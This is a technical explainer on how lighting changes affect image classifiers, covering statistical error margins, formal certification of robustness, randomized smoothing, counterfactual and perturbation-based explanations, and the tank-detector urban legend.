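Suppose the depot has 200 labelled photographs taken at dusk, and the classifier labels 170 of them correctly. Its measured accuracy at dusk is 85%. With another 200 photographs the figure would differ somewhat, and the usual 95% confidence interval shows by roughly how much:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin requires four times as many photographs. If the classifier had labelled all 200 correctly, this formula would give a margin of zero, which is far too optimistic. In that case, it is better to estimate the highest plausible error rate by dividing 3 by the number of photographs, which gives 1.5%.

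The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent. If they are 20 near-identical frames of each of 10 vans, the classifier will tend to get all the frames of a van right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is then closer to 10, and the margin of error is closer to 22 points.

Even a precise figure describes a group of images, not the one in front of the operator. The 15% is the share of vans at dusk that the classifier mislabels, not a random chance of error on each image, since an ordinary classifier gives the same label every time it runs on the same photograph. If the coming evenings resemble those in the sample, the operator can expect about 85 of the next 100 vans at dusk to be labeled correctly, but can't tell from the figure whether this van's label is correct.

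Dividing the photographs into narrower groups makes the accuracy figure more specific to the individual case. If the classifier got 95 of 100 white vans right and 75 of 100 dark ones, an operator looking at a dark van should expect 75% accuracy, not the overall 85%. But smaller groups have wider margins of error, 8.5 points for the dark vans, and grouping by weather and camera angle as well would soon leave too few photographs in each group for a useful estimate.

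Accuracy by condition can also hide large effects on individual cases. *Lost in Fog* (2026) measures a driving model's error under eight conditions, with 1,996 cases in each. Heavy fog raised the average error in the vehicle's predicted path by 0.09 metres, to 2.09. An average change this small could mean that fog slightly affected every case, or that it caused large errors in a few and had no effect on the rest.

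### Carrying bounds through a network

A certified range is a range of conditions over which the classifier's decision is proved not to change. Testing cannot normally establish one, as *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) explains. Even if an image keeps its label when rotated by 30 degrees and by 30.00009 degrees, some angle in between could still change the label.

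A computer can test every result of a single simple edit to an ordinary image file if the software rounds the result to the file's 256 levels per colour. Changing the offset can then produce at most 511 different images, and changing the gain about 65,000. Running the classifier on all of them proves how it responds to that edit for that photograph. But combining two or more edits produces far too many images to test, and there is no such limit on the number of images if the classifier reads unrounded values.

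Other proofs bound the output for a whole set of inputs at once. The simplest method starts with the lowest and highest possible values of every pixel. It uses these to bound every neuron in the first layer, uses those bounds to bound the second layer, and continues through to the scores. If the lowest possible margin is above zero, no input in the set can change the label.

These bounds are always valid, but they can be very loose. For offsets from −0.2 to 0.4 on the toy image, the bright patch lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and the dark one between 0 and 0.6. If the patches are treated independently, the margin can range from −5 (at 0.4 and 0.6) to 7 (at 1.0 and 0). The bounds therefore don't establish the margin's sign, although the true margin is 1.0 at every offset. They are loose because they allow the dark patch to brighten while the bright one darkens, which no offset can do. Writing the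 patches as 0.6 + *c* and 0.2 + *c* keeps track of the shared offset *c*, which cancels and leaves a margin of exactly 1.0.

Dividing the range into smaller pieces also helps. For a piece of width w, the independent bounds on the toy's margin are 1 − 10w and 1 + 10w. With seven equal pieces, w is about 0.086 and the lower bound is 0.14, so every piece passes and even the crude method certifies the whole range.

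In a real network, ReLU neurons make the shared offset hard to track. Suppose a neuron's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Its output is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones, so its graph bends at zero. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses the bend between two straight lines so that the output can still be bounded by simple formulas in the offset. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, it allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. Small errors like this add up over many layers. Dividing the offset's range into smaller pieces reduces them because fewer neurons have inputs that cross zero within each piece.

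Mohapatra and colleagues made such tools usable for lighting edits by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer takes one number, such as a change in lightness, and calculates all the pixels from it. It can also reproduce clipping, using a pair of ReLU neurons. On a network that classifies tiny colour photographs, tools that treated the pixels as independent certified an average lightness change of only 0.00043, on a scale from 0 to 1. The added layer raised this to 0.047, and dividing the range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A search for failures found them at an average change of 0.263, so the certified range could not have been much larger. The test used 200 images and checked each against only one randomly chosen wrong label, so the range that is safe against every wrong label could be smaller.

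Brightness is easier to handle than contrast. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) represents a brightness change as one extra input neuron that adds the same amount to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel, but most proof tools accept only sums with fixed weights, so each photograph needs its own network with the image fixed in advance.

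### The networks that proofs can handle

The competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, shows how the field has grown. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a test in which 16 numbers describe smooth variations in brightness across a picture, which is closer to uneven light than a single offset. The network had about 45,000 neurons and 363,000 weights. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list test sets built on VGG-16, a classifier for full-sized photographs, and on vision transformers, a newer design. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, extends CROWN by adjusting the enclosing lines to tighten the bounds and splitting difficult cases into smaller ones. Many of the competition's tests involve tiny changes to pixels, so a tool that can process a large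 network may still be unable to certify a useful range of light for it.

Networks that label every pixel are harder to verify. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the competitions included only simple such networks, with fewer than a million weights, and that proofs for larger ones either take too long or give bounds too loose to use.

Ghalan and colleagues certified steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each certificate on the urban road covered every blend at 133 positions and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. They used the basic version of CROWN and divided each range into 16 pieces. With only one number varying, using smaller pieces helped more than choosing the linear bounds by a more elaborate method.

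The certificates agreed with the driving results in all six cases of fog, night or low sun on a highway. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the group used laps on that highway to choose one constant in the steering limit, though a fairly wide range of values would have given the same results. On the urban road, with the constant unchanged, the certificates agreed in four of six cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network got no certificate. The proof had allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every position, which never happened on a lap. A depot that asks for a certificate covering unrealistic combinations of light could likewise reject a classifier that works well.

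Very close to a flip point, even a correct proof can predict a different output from the one the computer produces, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Under the 2026 competition's rules, a claimed failure that depended on a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

Some certified ranges are too small to matter for lighting. In *VerifIoU* (2024), a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed overlap between a detected runway and the real one to 0.34 in one image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is about half a grey level. The low guarantee could reflect a fragile network, loose bounds or both. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports more practical results, with driving networks checked under brightness ranges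 such as 80–120% and 60–140%. Each check took less than a second, and one network failed one of the five requirements.

### Certificates from random edits

Randomized smoothing adds a random offset to the photograph, runs the classifier, and repeats this thousands of times. The most frequent label becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Because randomized smoothing doesn't carry bounds through the network, it works for much larger classifiers than methods that do.

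Suppose the offsets follow a bell curve with a spread of σ, and "van" wins at least a share p of the runs. Brightening the original photograph by 0.1 only shifts the bell curve by 0.1. The old and new curves overlap heavily, so the share of "van" cannot fall far. The label is certain to stay the same for any offset smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the certified range is about 0.38 in either direction.

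*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to a range of image edits, including brightness and contrast, and tested it on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For brightness offsets of up to 0.4 in either direction, certified accuracy was 70.0%, meaning that this share of images got the correct label and a proof that the label holds throughout the range. An ordinary network scored 74.4% on the unedited images and 19.6% when an attack chose random offsets from the same range.

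Later work extended certification to gamma correction. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) presents the first image classifiers certified for it, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives results on ImageNet. *GSmooth* (2022) covers many more kinds of edit but scores about the same as TSS on contrast.

| Source | Images | Edit and range | Certified accuracy |
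|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Offset within ±0.4 | 70.0% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Offset within ±0.4 and contrast within ±40% | 61.4% |
| *General Lipschitz* | ImageNet | Offset within ±0.4 and contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 62% |
| *General Lipschitz* | ImageNet | Gamma 1.0 to 2.0 | 66% |
| *General Lipschitz* | ImageNet | Gamma 0.5 to 1.0 | 66% |
| *GSmooth* | CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | Contrast change below 0.4 | 82.5% |

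With 500 images, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the one-point difference between the two results for offset and contrast could be due to chance. The toy classifier would keep its label over both gamma ranges but not over the offset range, because the label flips at an offset of −0.3.

These certificates have three limitations. They apply to the smoothed classifier, so a depot that keeps using the original one gets no guarantee. They are statistical, and Li and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance of error for each. They also require running the classifier many times. Li and colleagues used 100,000 edited copies of each photograph, compared with 19 for the response curve described earlier. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls such sample sizes impractical for large models that take pictures and text, and studies how the certified range shrinks with fewer samples.

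The formula Li and colleagues certify also omits clipping. Their proof requires two edits in a row to be equivalent to one, which clipping prevents. Brightening the toy image by 0.6 and then darkening it by 0.6 should change nothing, but with clipping the bright patch ends at 0.4 and the label becomes "car". An overexposed photograph has already lost detail to clipping in the camera, so the certificate does not cover it.

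### From certified edits to real light

A proof about a formula is useful only if the formula affects the classifier as real light does. Ghalan and colleagues found that a standard fog formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way, so the group used rendered pictures instead.

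Another approach is to learn the set of possible changes from photographs. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a generative model trained on about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. The model represents a change of light with a few numbers. For a network that identifies the material at each pixel, training against the worst light in this set gave 35.4% accuracy under such light, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the random edits used in smoothing to follow the directions in which real data vary nearby. This gives stronger guarantees along meaningful changes than ordinary smoothing does.

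Yang and colleagues describe the change in words. CLIP turns an image and each written label into vectors of length one, and chooses the label whose vector is closest to the image's. Two captions, such as "a photo of a van" and "a dark photo of a van", define a plane among these vectors. Turning the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane by an angle φ, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives the margin between two labels as

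A cos φ + B sin φ + C

A single run of the model on the image gives the three constants, so we can use trigonometry to calculate every flip point. For example, if A = 0.2, B = 0 and C = −0.1, the decision flips at 60 degrees.

The proof is complete, but it concerns angles between vectors. To see whether the angles correspond to real changes, the group measured the share of the path on which the label stays the same and compared it with the share on a path fitted to real photographs. For lighting, the two shares differed by an average of 6.8 percentage points on pictures of food, 7.3 on human actions and 0 on textures. The zero is weak evidence, because it can arise when neither path changes the label. The model also ordered the photographs itself, and they differed in more than light. No result links an angle to an hour of the evening, so the operator could not use a 60-degree flip point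 to decide when to switch on the floodlight.

### Asking a model to predict its own answer

A vision-language model takes a picture and text and replies in words, so an operator could ask it whether it would still answer "van" if the scene were darker. No published test appears to have compared such predictions with a model's actual answers under different lighting. The closest evidence comes from tests that change something other than lighting.

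In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the information for a question. Each model answered and predicted what it would answer if given the rest. The researchers then supplied the missing part. In 78 of 80 settings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in the other two they never changed. When the task was to name a film's genres from its poster or plot summary, the answer changed for 70.1% of films in the median setting. The median rate of predicted change did not exceed 9.6% on any task.

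Answers change easily in the film task because adding a single genre counts as a different answer. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised the median predicted rate on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 settings. These models underestimate how much missing information would affect them. But a lighting question is different, because the model already has the image of the van and only has to predict the effect of dimming it.

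Models may also be poor at predicting how a change in lighting would alter an image. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tests whether they can tell a correct shadow from a rotated one. On pairs without other clues, the five best models were right 62.4% of the time and people 94.4%. A model that doesn't understand shadows could still predict its own label, but it could not reliably work out what a lower sun would do to the picture.

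Research on text gives mixed results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when language models were asked for a small change that would flip their own answer, they tended to propose larger changes than necessary, and that prompting them to predict their own responses did not help significantly. Training may help more. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained on experiments on their own behaviour learned to predict the effect of edits to a prompt, and the skill carried over to a different kind of test. Researchers disagree about whether such self-prediction involves special access to a model's own workings. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that models predict themselves better than other models do, while Song and colleagues attribute this to each model being most similar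 to itself.

A tester could easily check whether a model can predict the effect of lighting by showing it a photograph, asking what it would answer at half the brightness, and then showing it the darkened version in a fresh conversation. Darkening changed so few answers in VLM-RobustBench that a model could be right most of the time by always predicting "no change". The tester should therefore count how many of the actual changes the model predicted, and how many of its predicted changes did not occur. An operator gains little by asking a model to predict the effect of a photometric edit, since running the model on the edited picture takes about as long and gives the actual answer.

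## What sensitivity to lighting adds to an explanation

A response curve can help explain a label as well as predict it, because it shows how the output changes with the input, which attribution maps leave out. Rudner and Toner describe a sailboat photograph whose map partly highlights the ocean. The map suggests that the network uses the water to recognise the boat, but it doesn't show whether the same boat would get another label in a dry dock.

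### One map, several outcomes

The simplest attribution map shades each pixel by the size of its gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with that pixel. The toy classifier's gradients are 10 for the bright patch and −10 for the dark one, so the map shades both patches equally. The map is correct, but the operator can't learn from it that dimming the noon image by more than 25% flips the decision and that a moderate offset has no effect.

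The map is also the same at noon and dusk. At dusk, b is 0.3, d is 0.2 and the label is "car", but the gradients are still 10 and −10. An operator who compared the maps of the correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs would see no difference.

The gradients partly show how lighting affects the classifier's output, since software can combine them into the slope of the output with respect to a gain or an offset. An operator can't work out this slope from a map that shows only the gradients' sizes, because the map omits their signs and nobody can add up thousands of shaded pixels by eye.

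Lighting also affects the whole photograph, so a map cannot point to it as it can to a particular object or area. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) includes a map for a land bird that a network labelled "waterbird" because of the water behind it, and there the map can point to the water. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) list sensitivity to an image's colour profile among the faults that attribution methods can miss, and add that these methods cannot highlight the absence of a feature. In the depot's dusk photograph the missing feature is sunlight, so there are no sunlit pixels to mark.

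### Changing one factor and averaging the effect

A difference between the accuracy of the depot's classifier at noon and at dusk might have nothing to do with light. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of white vans and 75% of dark vans correctly in any light. If 80% of the vans at noon are white and only 20% of those at dusk are, its accuracy falls from 91% to 79%. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang and Balakrishnan, 2023) makes this point about collections of face photographs, in which pose and lighting vary along with everything else. Such collections support only conclusions about correlation, but changing one attribute while holding the others constant supports conclusions about cause.

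For light, the measurement is

effect of a lighting change = average of [score of the relit photograph − score of the original]

Each photograph is compared with an altered version of itself, so the mix of vans no longer matters. An average can still hide effects that cancel. Dimming the toy's noon image by 25% lowers the margin by 1.0. The same dimming raises the margin by 1.0 for a dark van on pale concrete (b = 0.2, d = 0.6), so the average change over the two images is zero. Counting the flips in each direction is therefore also worthwhile.

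Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested a smile classifier in this way. They later called the method image counterfactual sensitivity analysis. They trained a generator to turn a code of 128 numbers into a celebrity-style portrait. To find the direction in the space of codes that adds lipstick, they took the codes of 800 portraits with lipstick and 800 without, fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, and used the direction perpendicular to it. They made smiling faces equally common in both groups so that the direction would not also add a smile. They then generated random faces, moved each face's code a fixed step in the lipstick direction, and compared the classifier's outputs before and after.

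Adding lipstick changed 16.3% of the "not smiling" labels to "smiling" and only 1.7% of the "smiling" labels to "not smiling". Adding a goatee had the opposite effect, changing 12.4% of the "smiling" labels to "not smiling" and only 0.9% of the "not smiling" labels to "smiling". Random disturbance of the pictures would not obviously explain this difference. The classifier's errors on real photographs fit the same pattern. It wrongly detected a smile in 17.5% of the unsmiling faces with lipstick and 12.1% of those without.

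An edit meant to change only the lipstick may change other features too. Adding heavy make-up sometimes also removed a beard or altered the hair, because these features are correlated in the training photographs. The direction for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so Denton and colleagues disregarded its effect on the smile classifier. They checked the other directions by eye and left a test with human raters for later. A photometric edit avoids this problem because its formula specifies exactly what changes, but a relighting model may alter the van itself as well as the lighting.

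Someone also has to decide which factors should affect the output. A smile detector should respond to the shape of the mouth and not to lipstick. Lighting doesn't change whether a vehicle is a van, so a large effect of lighting on that label is a fault. But a classifier that reports whether a vehicle's headlights are on has to respond to some changes in light.

### The tank story

In a textbook story, the army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network performs perfectly, even on photographs held back from training, but does no better than chance on new ones. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the network has learned only to distinguish sunny lighting from cloudy.

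This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, found no original report of the failure. The versions disagree about nearly everything, including whether the tanks appeared in sun or under cloud. In one, the clue is the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range only in the morning. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told one in which a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend" and, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*, give no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year and left out the word "legend".

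The most likely origin of the tank story is an audience member's question. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. Eliezer Yudkowsky posted the email in the forum thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin wrote that he had suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this.

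The essay links his remark to work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in 1964. The link is inferred, but if it is right, the story is unfair to them. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. A related 1962 study describes a preprocessing step that removes overall brightness by comparing each point with its neighbours.

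Whatever its origin, the story is a good test case for explanations. The photographs held back from training could not have exposed the shortcut, because they contained the same two combinations as the training set. The other two combinations separate a network that detects tanks from one that detects brightness:

| Photograph | Output of a tank detector | Output of a brightness detector |
|---|---|---|
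| Tank, sunny (in the training set) | "tank" | "tank" |
| No tank, cloudy (in the training set) | "no tank" | "no tank" |
| Tank, cloudy | "tank" | "no tank" |
| No tank, sunny | "no tank" | "tank" |

The researchers could have tested whether their classifier was detecting brightness without waiting for different weather, by darkening the tank photographs step by step and drawing a response curve for each. A pure brightness detector changes its label at the same average brightness on every photograph, whether or not it shows a tank and regardless of which edit darkens it. The toy classifier's output depends on lighting, but it isn't a pure brightness detector, because the average brightness at which its label changes varies with the edit.

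The right test depends on the version of the story. In Minsky's version, where the film was badly developed, darkening the photographs would expose the network's reliance on brightness. It might not expose a network that had learned to rely on shadows, because a darkened sunny photograph still has its shadows. Testing for that requires relit images, or real photographs of the same woods in both sunny and cloudy weather.

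The essay argues that a modern network is much less likely to learn brightness alone, because engineers often standardise each image's brightness, brighten and darken the training images at random, and start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a large and varied collection. It adds that an attribution map would give a warning, because the highlighted pixels would be scattered instead of covering the tank. That seems right, but scattered pixels would only show that something was wrong. The operator would still have to change the brightness to find out that brightness was the cause.

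### Shortcuts in real data

Most well-documented shortcuts depend on something other than light. Bender and colleagues worked with the chemical company BASF on images of rat ovaries, in which a network had to tell "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg. But growing follicles tend to be larger, and 1,235 of the 1,507 images show either a small primordial follicle or a big growing one, so a network that used only size would be right 82% of the time.

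The group therefore measured accuracy separately for small and big follicles of each type and averaged the four figures. A rule based only on size would score 50% on this measure. The trained network scored 65.9%, so it had learned more than size but still relied on it. The counterfactual images showed this reliance, because the generator changed the follicle's size but kept the same cell layers when producing an image meant to get the other label.

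Their correction method uses such pictures as training data:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Have a "teacher" judge whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

The score on follicles rose to 83.9%. The best rival method reached 79.8%, although it had information about which images contained the misleading feature. The new counterfactuals changed the cell layers instead of the size.

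The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which a depot would not have. When random decisions replaced the teacher's judgements, the classifier's accuracy fell back to chance.

Two of their other tests are closer to lighting. The first used the squares described earlier, with their background-brightness shortcut, and correction raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5%. The second used tissue samples from different hospitals, whose stains and scanners give the images different colours. Correction raised the score there from 55.3% to 78.7%, slightly below a rival method's 81.3%.

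The brightness shortcut was artificial, and the group had chosen the tissue images so that the hospital nearly always matched the diagnosis. Researchers often have to strengthen a shortcut before they can study it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, where the known shortcut is the jet of water. When trained on ordinary photographs, the classifier labelled at least 99.6% of new ones correctly. The researchers had nothing to repair, so they removed the exceptions to the shortcut from the training set. A shortcut may therefore do little harm until conditions change, as they do every evening at the depot.

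Any such test also needs a control, because a network's output shifts a little under almost any edit. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test with such a control for X-rays, where a classifier can use the angle of view as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The researchers tested a classifier on each original image, a counterfactual showing a different view, and copies with harmless changes such as a flip or a small shift in colour. As they strengthened the shortcut in the training data, accuracy declined slowly on the original images but fell towards chance on the counterfactuals. A depot could compare relit photographs with slightly cropped ones in the same way, and if both change the label equally often, the light is not the main problem.

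### Whether a response curve explains anything

A sceptic might say that a response curve describes what the classifier does without explaining why. Knowing that the label changes at 75% brightness is like knowing that a car stalls in cold weather, which is useful but doesn't explain what happens in the engine. Philosophers have made a similar complaint about counterfactual explanations in general. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, discusses a review by Chou and colleagues, who argue that these explanations do not clearly provide causal understanding.

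The main reply comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that explaining an event means identifying the factors it depends on and showing how it depends on them. A good explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) bases an explanation method, CLEAR Image, on this account. CLEAR Image divides an image into regions, replaces different combinations of them with the matching regions of a generated contrast image, and fits an equation that predicts the classifier's output from which original regions remain. It also reports how far the equation's predictions are from the classifier's outputs.

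Woodward's standard is stricter than it may sound. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a single counterfactual fails it, because an explanation also needs an equation that supports the counterfactual. "The label would have been 'van' with the floodlight on" is one such isolated fact. The toy scene's equation does better. With *s* for the sun, *k* for the sky and γ for the floodlight, each as a share of full strength, the margin is

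m = 3s + k + 3γ − 3

An equation that gives the classifier's output as a function of the lights shows which light matters most, how the lights combine, and where the label changes for any mixture of them. A response curve is a slice through this equation, so it explains more than a single counterfactual but less than the full equation.

The full equation matters most when either of two causes would be sufficient on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. White and colleagues give the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Suppose the floodlight is on at noon, so that the margin is 4. Removing either the sun or the floodlight leaves a margin of 1, and the label stays "van". Removing both gives a margin of −2 and the label "car". A tester who changed one light at a time and recorded only labels would conclude that neither light mattered. A tester who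 recorded margins would see that each removal lowers the margin by 3.

The sceptic is right that one curve can fit several mechanisms. A second classifier could ignore the dark patch and have the margin 6.67b − 3. When a gain dims the noon image, its curve would be identical to the toy's, and both would flip at 0.75. But an offset of −0.15 would flip the second classifier and have no effect on the toy, so another change to the input can tell the two mechanisms apart. A researcher can also change the network's internal states, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes. This too answers questions about what would have been different, so on Woodward's account learning the mechanism is more of the same kind of explanation.

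Psychologists have long worked this way. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains what people perceive and do by specifying how it would have differed if certain factors had been altered. He defends this account against the view that only mechanisms explain. A network is a mathematical function, so "cause" may be the wrong word to use about it. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that it is better not to think of such systems in strictly causal terms, but that intervening on them still makes sense. This makes little difference at the depot, because the floodlight, the camera and the computer are physical objects.

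Woodward's account seems strong enough to answer the operator's question of why the label is "car" this evening when it was "van" at noon. The response to light does not explain how the network came to depend on contrast. Explaining that would require examining the training data, as in the follicle study.

### When ignoring the light is a fault

A classifier can have a flat response curve because it ignores useful information in the image. A program that outputs "van" for every picture, for example, has a perfectly flat curve. Standardising each image also flattens the curve by discarding information. It turns the toy example's two patches into +1 and −1, so the margin is 17 whenever the first patch is brighter, whether the original values are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.41 and 0.40. The classifier can then no longer distinguish a strong contrast from a very weak one.

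Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested the effect of lighting on models that use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. In simulation, a well-chosen spotlight cut the success rate of one model, SmolVLA, to zero. Without the spotlight, the rate was between 58% and 89%, depending on the set of tasks. After the group retrained SmolVLA on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the spotlight made almost no difference.

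The retrained model had evidently achieved this by no longer using colour. On one set of tasks, removing all colour from the images lowered the original model's success rate from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the retrained model scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey.

This caused no problems until a task depended on colour. The group instructed a real robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball, 80 times for each model, in ordinary light. The original model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained one in 48.8%. The percentages imply that the retrained model took the correct ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what choosing at random would give. The original model took the wrong ball twice.

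The remedy was to leave hue out of the random changes and keep the rest. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials in ordinary light, where it never took the wrong ball, and in 88.8% under the spotlight. The remedy worked less well on a second model, π0.5, whose success rate rose from 47.5% before retraining to 51.3% after. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training had left it poor at telling colours apart.

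A depot that admits only its own yellow vans could make the same mistake. Training the classifier to ignore every shift in colour would protect it against orange sunset light, but might leave it unable to tell a yellow van from a white one. Its response curve for coloured light would be flat whether or not it could tell them apart. To find out, the depot could photograph a yellow van and a white one under the same light and check that the labels differ.

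## Where explanations based on altered inputs fail

An engineer can test whether a classifier uses a van's yellow paint by covering the paint in the photograph and running the classifier again. Several popular explanation tools automate this test. They produce perturbation-based explanations, which record how the output changes when the tool alters the input. A response curve for brightness is also a perturbation-based explanation. Researchers have found serious faults in the tools that cover parts of a picture, and some of those faults also affect lighting tests.

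### How occlusion, LIME and SHAP work

Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the predicted class's score falls at each position. Plotting these drops over the image produces an attribution map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, describes occlusion as a foundational technique.

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, hides many regions at once. It works in three steps:

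1. Divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. The default number is 50, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).
2. Make 1,000 copies of the picture, grey out a random set of regions in each, and run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit an equation that predicts the score by adding up one weight for each region left visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more.

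The weights are the explanation. SHAP also hides sets of regions, but it estimates each region's Shapley value. This quantity from game theory is the average change in the output when the region is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the regions. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) point out that the random choice of copies can give different explanations for the same picture and classifier.

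Every pixel in an image must have a value, so software hides a region by replacing its pixel values with others. The toy classifier shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. Its margin is 10(b − d) − 3, where the bright patch b is 0.6 and the dark patch d is 0.2. If each patch counts as one region, a region's attribution is how much the margin falls when the software hides that region.

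| Fill | Bright patch | Dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 6 | −2 |
| Grey (0.4, the picture's average) | 2 | 2 |
| White (1) | −4 | 8 |

The toy model's margin is a weighted sum, so occlusion, SHAP and LIME all give these numbers (LIME only if its fit does not penalise large weights). With a black fill, the bright patch supports "van" and the dark patch counts against it. A white fill reverses the signs. Each row is correct for the picture it compares with the photograph, but an operator who saw only one row would not know that the result depends on the choice of picture.

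### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

Covering part of a picture with a grey square creates a further problem with a real network, because its training photographs did not contain such squares. The score may fall because the picture is unlike those photographs, even if the hidden region did not matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, and these scored 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to label most of the photographs. Of the 76 points the original network lost, missing information can account for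 about 13 at most. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the retrained networks may have learned to use clues that the original ignored.

The group used retraining to test attribution methods and called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A method ranks the pixels of every picture, the software replaces the top-ranked share in both the training and the test pictures, and a new network learns from the altered training pictures. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking, although they had appeared to work when tested without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias connected with how blurry an attribution map is.

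In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. A grid of black squares somewhat resembles a crossword. When they hid a random half of each photograph in a large collection, the labels clustered in a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of a picture was missing, most of the network's new labels were unrelated to the object.

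LIME relies on the scores of such pictures. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours and compared its highest-ranked regions. For ResNet-50, the top regions under two different colours matched little more often than two random selections would. The group then hid the top-ranked regions behind black squares to see how soon the label changed. It changed no sooner with LIME's ranking for that network than with a ranking made for a different network or a random one. The rankings may still have had some value, because the black squares were changing the labels anyway and would have masked any difference.

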